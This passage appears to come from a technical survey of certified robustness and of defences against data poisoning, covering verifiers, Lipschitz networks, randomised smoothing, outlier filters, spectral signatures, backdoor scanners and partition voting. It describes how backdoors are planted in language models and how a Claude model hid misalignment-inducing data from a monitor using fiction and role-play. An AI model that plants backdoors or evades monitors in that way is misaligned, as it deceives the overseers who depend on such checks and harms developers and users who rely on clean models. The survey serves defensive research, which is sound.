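At the smaller limit of 2/255, the standard network reached 66.04% and a wider version 60.28%. The wider network could still be more robust, because α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.33% of its pictures, compared with 6.58% for the standard one. If all the undecided pictures were robust, the wider network would score higher.

Verifiers can also have bugs. For eight of the thirteen, the organisers recorded at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The largest count, 955, came from a verifier called Agate, whose developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in its output. Such errors are harmless because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is more dangerous. When verifiers disagreed, the organisers accepted a claim of failure only if it came with a valid counterexample, so a false proof could go unnoticed if no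 competitor found one. Many verification algorithms also analyse the network as if it computed with exact real numbers. In practice it runs with limited precision, and rounding can make the results differ when scores are nearly tied. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program could check.

### Networks that change slowly by design

A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than $L$ times that distance. For a classifier with a known constant, the certificate takes one run and a division. Let $F_y(x)$ be the highest score and $F_j(x)$ the runner-up. Brau and colleagues give the safe $\ell_2$ distance as

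$$C(x) = \frac{F_y(x) - F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because a change can lower one score and raise the other at the same time. With $L = 1$ and scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the prediction is safe against changes of size up to $0.4/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$.

Standard image networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows how large it is after training. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper bound, but it is often too large to be useful. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product of the layers' constants is 100, which makes the certified distance a hundred times smaller than it could be.

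Orthogonal layers avoid this waste. They rotate or reflect their input without changing any lengths, so each layer, and any stack of them, has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. An ordinary gradient step would make a layer stretch some directions, so training needs a way to keep the layers orthogonal. Early methods added a penalty for stretching, which brought the layers close to orthogonal but didn't guarantee it. Other methods compute the weights from unrestricted parameters using a formula that always gives an orthogonal result, which adds computation to every training step.

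Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a way to keep weight matrices orthogonal with less computation, and used it to train networks with up to two billion parameters. At each training step they multiply the current weights by a small rotation, which a few terms of a series approximate well when the step is short. Once per pass through the data, they replace each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated error. Their networks take absolute values, which preserves a vector's length, instead of using the ReLU, which discards negative values.

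When the scores are nearly tied, a constant of 1 gives valid but tiny certificates, so developers train these networks with a loss that rewards a wide margin between the correct class and the runner-up. This approach doesn't work for attention, the central operation of today's language models. Attention multiplies parts of the input by one another, so there is no limit to how fast its output can change. Researchers have built substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network based on attention, with certificates at distances comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

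The table gives the best CIFAR-10 results in Ladner and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. None of them depends on random sampling.

| Limit on the change | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | Exact verification | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Exact verification | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| $\ell_2$ 36/255 | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 81.7% |
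| $\ell_2$ 72/255 | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| $\ell_2$ 108/255 | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 55.8% |

The $\ell_2$ rows look much better partly because their limits allow much smaller changes to the picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by 8/255 moves the picture an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74, four times the last row's limit of 0.42. Even changing all of them by 2/255 moves it 0.43, slightly more than that limit. The Lipschitz network was also trained on extra pictures from an image generator.

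### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing leaves the network as it is and changes how the defender uses it. Let $f$ be any classifier and let $\varepsilon$ be random noise, drawn independently for each pixel from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier returns the class that $f$ most often assigns to noisy copies of $x$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big).$$

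The first certificates for this method came from differential privacy. Cohen and colleagues later proved the largest radius that the vote alone can justify.

Suppose $f$ assigns class A to at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$, and any other class to at most a share $p_B$. An attacker moves $x$ by a distance $r$ in some direction. The proof has to hold for every classifier that satisfies the bounds $p_A$ and $p_B$, so it is based on the worst one.

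Moving the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Points that lie far out in the attacker's direction become more common, and points on the opposite side become rarer. Class A loses the most votes if $f$ assigns it to the points that become rarest. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction, with class A behind it. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For class A to have the share $p_A$ before the attack, the boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The attack moves the centre of the cloud $r$ closer to the boundary, and the share of class A falls to

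$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big).$$

By the same reasoning, the share of any other class can rise to at most $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma\big)$. Class A stays ahead as long as the first share exceeds the second, which is true for every $r$ below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p_A) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B) \approx -1.28$, so the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64$. An attacker who moves the picture by 0.3 can reduce the share of class A to 75% at worst. A move of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, so the proof guarantees the prediction only for smaller moves.

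The formula gives the correct safe distance of 0.1 for the three-pixel classifier. The classifier's weight vector has Euclidean length 3, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ gives the score a standard deviation of 1.5. A score of 0.3 stays positive in $\Phi(0.2)$, or about 58%, of the noisy copies, so the radius is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. For a deep network, the true safe distance may be larger, but nobody can prove a larger one from the two shares alone.

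### What the votes cost

No one can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues first guess the winning class from 100 noisy copies. They then classify 100,000 fresh copies, compute a lower limit for $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use 1 minus that limit as the upper limit for $p_B$. A small sample reduces the radius they can certify. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.87 instead of 0.9, and the radius in the worked example falls from 0.64 to 0.56.

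The sample size also puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the defender can conclude only that $p_A$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. The largest provable radius is then $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.001^{1/n})$:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower limit for $p_A$ | Largest radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9332 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
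| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Using a thousand times as many noisy copies of an input increases the largest change that can be certified by a factor of about two and a half. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but for 12% of photographs the vote was too close to give an answer. An attacker can make this happen more often by altering a picture so that two classes receive nearly equal votes.

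The other way to get a larger radius is to add more noise, but noise also hides what the picture shows. No single noise level works well at both small and large radii, so Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use a second model to choose the level for each picture. They also smooth this second model and certify that its choice stays the same near the picture, since an attacker could try to influence it. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' certified radii, and their failure probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, the method achieved a relative improvement in certified accuracy of 15.6% to 20% over earlier methods that adapt the noise, at radii between 0.5 and 1. It requires about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

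The theorem applies to any base classifier, but one that was not trained on noisy pictures will give erratic votes and small radii. Developers either train it on noisy pictures or put a diffusion model in front of it to remove the noise. The guarantee also holds for the second option, because the proof treats the diffusion model and the classifier together as $f$ and does not depend on how well either works. The purification defences that collapsed under better attacks were similar but lacked this guarantee.

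Some proposals reduce the computation by giving up part of this generality. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noisy runs with a formula that approximates how noise spreads through the network, and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. They then sample from the approximate distribution and compute a confidence limit in the usual way. That limit accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the approximation, so the certificate needs a separate argument that the approximation is safe.

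### A cheaper certificate that holds on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, November 2026) compared the main options on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.14. Smoothing reached a certified accuracy of 56.08% with 2,000 runs per image, of which 50 chose the label and 1,950 supplied the proof. A Lipschitz network from 2023 reached 35.0% with a single run. The newer network by Hu and colleagues reaches 41.2% at the same radius, still about 15 points below smoothing. Counting runs also makes that network look more efficient than it is, because it has two billion parameters and the smoothed one has about 25 million. At a radius of 1, the Lipschitz approach is proportionally further behind, with 22.4% compared with the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached by smoothing in 2019.

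Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a proxy certificate that needs one run of the model instead of the 1,950. They add noise to the picture once, run the model, and approve the prediction if the model's score for the label exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. A high score alone doesn't prove that the prediction survives small changes, so the guarantee has to come from how they choose $\lambda$.

The defender takes a few hundred unlabelled pictures of the kind the system will meet and runs the full smoothing certificate on each. A false approval, in which the proxy approves a prediction that an attack has changed, can happen only on pictures that fail the full certificate. The defender therefore picks the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of those pictures. To keep false approvals under attack to at most 5%, the rate on unattacked pictures must be lower, because an attacker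 can raise the chance that a noisy copy passes. The worst-case argument for smoothing limits this rise. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of 0.14, the permitted rate is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - 0.28)$, or about 2.7%. With 500 calibration pictures and a small correction for the sample size, the proxy may approve at most 12 that failed the full certificate.

On ImageNet, the proxy approved and correctly classified 48.53% of images. Each image took 51 runs, because the label still came from a vote of 50. The measured false approval rate was 2.29%. A defender can also run the full certificate on the images the proxy rejects, which raises the average to 829 runs per image and recovers the approval rate of full smoothing.

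The savings disappear at larger radii. At 0.5 the proxy reached 28.04%, compared with 47.62% for smoothing, and Zargarbashi and colleagues list no result for it at 0.75. That is because the permitted rate at 0.75 is about 0.08% and the correction for 500 calibration pictures alone is 0.2%, so the only threshold that qualifies approves nothing.

The proxy's guarantee is marginal, which makes it weaker than smoothing's pointwise guarantee. The 5% limit is an average over future pictures and possible calibration sets. If the proxy approves 56% of pictures, as it did here, the limit allows almost one in eleven approvals to be false.

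The guarantee covers an attacker who alters each picture in the worst way within the radius, but it assumes that the attacker does not choose which pictures to submit. Zargarbashi and colleagues state this assumption and suggest uses such as auditing large data sets, where a known average error is acceptable. The same average would offer little protection for a door lock that recognises faces, because a burglar needs the lock to accept only one face.

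### Whether a certificate protects anyone

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They note that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so even a picture an attacker has already altered can have one. A user who sees the word "certified" may take it as a sign that the input is genuine and drop other precautions.

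On ImageNet, smoothing certified 70.06% of the images at radius 0.14, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly classified. About one in five certified answers was therefore wrong, even without an attacker.

A certificate protects a correctly classified picture. If the model is right about the original and the certified radius is 0.14, an attacker who moves the picture by less than 0.14 cannot change the answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant under such an attack, but object that the defender sees only the picture that arrives and cannot tell from the certificate whether the prediction is correct.

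The defender can still use a certificate for the received picture to rule out errors caused by an attack. Suppose attackers can move a picture by at most $r$, and the defender accepts a prediction only if the received picture has a certified radius larger than $r$. For any accepted prediction, the original picture then lies inside the certified region, so the model would have given it the same answer. An accepted prediction can therefore be wrong only if the model would also have been wrong about the original.

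In the three-pixel example, the certificate for the altered picture $(0.40,\ 0.30,\ 0.50)$ reaches only 0.033, so a defender who expects changes of up to 0.20 would reject the wrong output "go". To get a large enough certificate for "go", the attacker would have to change the picture by more than 0.30, which is outside the limit.

An attacker can still cause rejections, as with any classifier that may abstain. A change of length $r$ can reduce the certified radius by up to $r$, so the original input needs a radius of about $2r$ to guarantee that it will still be accepted after an attack. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 53.61% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 and 47.62% at 0.5. Against attacks of up to 0.25, smoothing therefore guarantees a correct prediction on about 54% of the images, but guarantees that the defender will also accept that prediction on only about 48%.

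Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, who can use a published radius to avoid searching where no adversarial examples exist. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This makes sense when outsiders can only submit queries. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the radius himself, and the proof still holds against him.

The objection still applies fully where the defender only hopes that the attacker will stay within the limit. A certificate does not show that the received picture lies within $r$ of a genuine one. Someone who rotates a road sign by a few degrees or puts a sticker on it may change the picture by many times the certified radius, and the wrong answer can then pass the defender's test.

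## Filtering, inspecting and repairing: tested defences against poisoning

Every certificate described so far takes the trained model as given. If an attacker has poisoned the training data, a certificate may prove only that the attacker's chosen answer is stable. Developers therefore try to keep poison out of the data, detect it there, or find and remove its effects in the trained model. Each defence relies on poison leaving some trace, and none comes with a proof that all poison leaves that trace.

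### Checking where data and models come from

The easiest defence to apply compares a file with a record of what it should contain. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two different files with the same hash. The publisher of a data set announces its hash, and the developer recomputes it after downloading. If the two hashes differ, the file changed on the way. A digital signature also shows that whoever approved the file held a certain secret key.

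A hash detects only changes made after the publisher computed it, so it misses any poison already in the data set. Much of the text that language models learn from comes from web pages that anyone can edit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common collection of training text.

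Signatures fail when an attacker gains the ability to sign. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how, in June 2026, attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 software packages with supply-chain integrity signatures. These packages were ordinary software, but signed data sets have the same weakness.

Many developers start from a checkpoint, a saved model that somebody else has trained. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints can both let an attacker run code on the victim's computer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways of tampering with a checkpoint. An attacker can hide malicious code in the model's files that runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners look for such code, and Microsoft offers a scanning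 service for prominent models in its catalogue. An attacker can also train a backdoor into the weights, which are tables of numbers and contain no code for a malware scanner to recognise.

### How much poison a filter can afford to miss

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the 250-document experiment jointly. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes up to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

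Gibberish does little harm in itself, but the team chose it because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they made one model switch from English to German and fine-tuned another (trained a finished model further) to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The team did not establish whether a backdoor planted in the main training run survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. More complicated behaviour may also need more poisoned examples.

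Filtering is harder when an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents that get through. A filter that catches 99% of them still lets 250 through if the attacker plants 25,000.

### Removing outliers

Outlier removal, also called sanitisation, relies on poisoned examples looking unusual. According to *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), these filters assess examples using their nearest neighbours, their training loss, or their position after the data is compressed into fewer dimensions.

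Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much damage is still possible after outlier removal, whatever the attacker adds. Their attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned points to $n$ clean ones. The defender discards every point outside a permitted region $F$, for example every point too far from the centre of its class, and trains a linear classifier on the rest. For any parameters $\theta$, the total loss on the data that remains, divided by $n$, is at most

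$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \;+\; \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

The sum covers the clean points, and the second term is the loss the poisoned points would add if each were the worst one the filter lets through. Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss, so that loss cannot exceed the smallest value of $U$. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean points alone cannot exceed that value either. An attack can therefore do little damage if some $\theta$ fits the clean data well and gives no point in $F$ a high loss.

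The argument assumes that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data, which is reasonable for a large data set and a suitably regularised model. It also assumes that the model hardly changes when the filter removes some clean points. Under these assumptions, Steinhardt and colleagues showed that adding 30% poisoned data could not push the error above 7% when telling handwritten 1s from 7s, or above 10% when telling dogs from fish. The best attacks they found reached an error of only 4%. On film reviews, however, an attack with 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews have many irrelevant features, which give the attacker many ways to place harmful points inside $F$.

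These bounds of 7% and 10% also assume that the filter uses the true centre of each class. A real filter has to estimate the centre from data that includes the poison. Suppose the clean points of a class centre on 0 along some axis, and the filter discards anything more than 3 away from the average. An attacker who adds 30% poisoned points at 3.9 moves the average to 0.9, so the poisoned points lie exactly 3 from it and the filter keeps them. With 5%, he could place them no further out than 3.15. Steinhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. With up to 5% poison they could certify both image tasks, but at 30% an attack on the digits raised the error to 40%.

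Koh and colleagues concluded in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that sanitisation fails against attackers who plan for it. A filter based on nearest neighbours, for example, has trouble with poisoned points that lie close together, because none of them looks isolated. Some defenders use a small set of trusted examples as a reference. Koh and colleagues point out that a developer with enough trusted data could train on that alone. Attackers can also target a small trusted set, since poisoned examples with plausible labels can get past a human reviewer.

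Targeted poisoning is particularly hard to filter. *Witches' Brew* (2020) describes such an attack on CIFAR-10, which makes limited changes to 4% of the training pictures. An outlier filter that discarded 500 pictures removed 248 poisoned ones on average, compared with 200 for random removal, and left about 1,750 poisoned pictures in the training set.

### Spectral signatures

A poisoned picture that looks ordinary may still stand out inside the network. A network turns each picture into successive lists of internal values, and a late list, written $R(x)$, holds the features that matter most for the decision. Training tends to amplify a trigger in this list because the trigger strongly predicts the attacker's label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) based a filter on this effect in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*.

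They train a network on the suspect data, take all the pictures with a given label, and subtract the average list $\bar R$ from each $R(x_i)$. Then they find the unit vector $v$ along which the results vary most, the top singular vector in the language of linear algebra. Each picture gets the score

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

They discard the highest-scoring pictures, 1.5 times as many as the maximum number of poisoned pictures they expect, and train a network from scratch on the rest.

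To see why this can work, suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the pictures with this label is poisoned. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average clean list and the average poisoned list, and let neither group have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The variance of the mixture along a unit vector $u$ is then at most

$$\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(\Delta\cdot u)^2.$$

If $\Delta$ is long, the second term dominates, $v$ points roughly along $\Delta$, and the poisoned pictures get high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that if $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, there is a threshold with less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean pictures above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned pictures below it. The condition requires the two averages to be at least about 7.7$\sigma$ apart with 10% poison, and about 24.5$\sigma$ apart with 1%. The proof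 does not show that an attacker's poison will meet this condition.

The poison did stand out in most of their tests on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class. A selection:

| Target class | Poisoned pictures added | Attack success before | Poisoned pictures left | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
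| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% |

Networks trained without poisoned data made the same mistakes on 0.1% to 1.2% of the test pictures, so the filter removed nearly the whole effect. It missed the most poisoned pictures when the network had only partly learned the backdoor, which makes sense because the method depends on the network amplifying the trigger. It did not work on raw pixels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models that process computer code instead of images.

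The standard attack in these tests adds a visible trigger to pictures and gives them the wrong label. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of the filter on poisoned pictures with no visible trigger and correct labels. The testers told the filter which class to search and let it flag 135 pictures, of which only 100 could be poisoned. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned pictures, and in its best case it found about half. The model's internal values for the poisoned pictures were hardly separated from those for the clean ones.

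### Screening text, one example at a time

Developers of language models often have another model read the training data and flag harmful content. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They instructed a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers do not want, and let Claude practise against the monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the monitor and still made the small model misaligned, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The experiment favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of several defences. But a monitor that looks for visible harm can miss data whose harm appears only in what a model learns from it.

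An example's effect also depends on the rest of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model trained only on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

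Clarke and colleagues explain this by what the model learns to associate with German. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the task of continuing a number list always occur together, so training can link German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which makes the name the better predictor of German. In a small digit classifier, adding clean contrasting digits similarly raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on types of digit that the attacker had never poisoned.

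Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments used two small language models and data the researchers built for the purpose, and nobody has tried this on a full training run. Even so, an auditor who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone and finds nothing wrong can't conclude that the batch is safe to mix with other data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify the source of the data before mixing. They have not tested this as a defence, but when they removed all the names from the German experiment, the effect disappeared in every setting.

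### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A developer who downloads a model often has no access to its training data and can inspect only the model. As with image classifiers, accuracy on clean inputs doesn't help reveal a backdoor. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a backdoored model agrees with users' wrong suggestions almost every time after a certain phrase. Without the phrase, it answers about 88% of questions correctly, the same as it would without the backdoor.

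For an image classifier with few classes, the defender can search for the trigger directly. For each class, the defender uses gradients to look for a small pattern that makes the classifier assign pictures of all other classes to that class. If an unusually small pattern is enough for one class, that is a sign of a backdoor. The search doesn't carry over well to language models, because words cannot change by tiny amounts and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about $3\times10^{22}$ possible triggers of five tokens.

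Backdoored models also tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to shorten the search. Its scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and generates continuations under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, with the trigger. The scanner collects recurring strings and tries each one in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger changes the output sharply and makes it more predictable, and the model's attention mechanism processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

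The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because other inputs can also set off backdoors in language models. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even words distinct from the original trigger could set off a backdoor.

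Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues work, tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, where the output varies. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of the six models tested.

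Triggers that consist of a topic or a situation are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responds to enthusiasm about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier problem, in which the defender already knows the bad behaviour and only needs to find what triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

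An attacker with access to the weights may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in a capable AI agent. The technique requires no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Scanning the training data could not find such a backdoor, and the model has no poisoned examples to memorise and leak. However, the altered weights look anomalous, and Microsoft found that leading AI agents can spot them.

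### Repairing a model

Further training on clean data, the obvious repair, may not remove the backdoor. Suppose the three-pixel classifier has a fourth input $x_4$, which is 1 if the picture shows a sticker and 0 otherwise, with a weight of −5. Adding the sticker to the picture that scored 0.3 lowers its score to −4.7, so the classifier outputs "go". The gradient of the loss with respect to this weight is proportional to $x_4$, which is 0 for every clean picture, so gradient descent on clean pictures never changes the weight.

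In a deep network the trigger shares weights with ordinary features, so clean training can weaken the backdoor. In the 250-document study, at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor that made the model switch languages. How quickly it weakened depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

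Repair is easier when the bad behaviour needs no trigger, because clean examples then contradict it directly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models that became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect answers. Further training on correct health advice reduced misaligned responses to 0.5% in only 35 steps. In the same work, an internal feature linked to the misalignment gave early warning. It became active when 5% of the training data was incorrect, while the misaligned behaviour appeared only at some point between 25% and 75%.

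Pruning removes neurons instead of retraining them. In the example with the sticker, the fourth input is idle on every clean picture, so a defender could delete it without losing accuracy on those pictures. In pruning, defenders look for neurons that are similarly idle on clean inputs, and they often do some clean training afterwards to repair the side effects. Pruning fails if the backdoor uses neurons that the model also needs for clean inputs. A neuron that responds to the trigger is also not always the right one to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that recognised a trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response. Removing certain other features did suppress the response.

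### What a clean scan shows

If a scanner recovers a phrase that reliably sets off harmful behaviour, anyone can confirm the finding by running the model. A clean result is weaker evidence, especially if attackers can use the scanner too. Suppose one model in a hundred in a public repository has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 90% of them without false alarms. A model that passes has about a one in a thousand chance of having a backdoor. But testers measure figures like 90% on backdoors they planted themselves. If attackers run the same scanner on their models and upload only those that pass, it will find none of their backdoors, and a model that passes will still have a one in a hundred chance of having one.

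Researchers have also proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, assuming certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve. Microsoft recommends using its scanner alongside a secure build process, adversarial testing and monitoring of the model in use.

A clean scan also applies only to what was scanned. Someone can still edit the weights after the developer inspects the data. If the developer inspects the weights, he can record their hash and check it again before deployment. A matching hash rules out later changes to the file, but not a backdoor that the scanner missed.

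## Certificates that a prediction survives poisoned training data

A developer who cannot find all the poison in a data set can still train a model in a way that provably limits the poison's effect. The most successful method splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each part, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Other methods add random noise to the training labels or calculate which parameters a poisoned training run could produce.

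### Splitting the data and taking a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) assign each training record to one of $k$ parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that computes a number from that record alone. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$. They then train one model on each part. The models vote on the class of each new input, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the class listed first.

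Because the hash function assigns each record without regard to the others, inserting or deleting one record changes only one part. If the developer instead assigned records to the parts in rotation, an attacker could insert one record at the start and push every later record into a different part, which might change all the models. Levine and Feizi also sort the records in each part and fix the random seed, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

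The certificate follows by counting. Suppose class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes and an attacker makes at most $r$ insertions or deletions. At most $r$ parts change, so at most $r$ models change their votes. Each changed vote can take one vote from $c$ and give one to a rival, which reduces the lead by at most two. The prediction is therefore safe for every $r$ up to

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

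where $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are 50 parts, and 36 models vote for "cat", 9 for "dog" and 5 for other classes. The lead is 27, so the formula gives 13, whichever class would win a tie. If 13 models switch from "cat" to "dog", "cat" still wins by 23 votes to 22. With a fourteenth switch, "dog" would win by 23 to 22. Fourteen poisoned records might therefore change the answer, but only if each is in a different part and each changes its model's vote. The proof assumes that the attacker can always do this, although a real attack may need many more records.

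Altering an existing record counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part. So in the example, the certificate covers 13 added records but only 6 altered ones.

The defender doesn't need a clean copy of the data, because the same argument works in reverse. If a prediction by models trained on the received data has a certificate of 13, and the attacker made at most 13 changes, then models trained on the clean data would have made the same prediction.

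The proof also holds for any fixed input, including one that contains a backdoor trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore counts backdoors among the attacks that voting covers, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. For an input $x'$ with the trigger, the certificate proves that the vote of the models trained on poisoned data, $f'(x')$, equals the vote of the models trained on clean data, $f(x')$. It does not prove that $f(x')$ equals the prediction for the original input, and the defender may not have the clean models needed to check.

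### How many poisoned records a vote can withstand

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and a set of German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the largest number of insertions and deletions at which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Collection | Training pictures | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
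|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |

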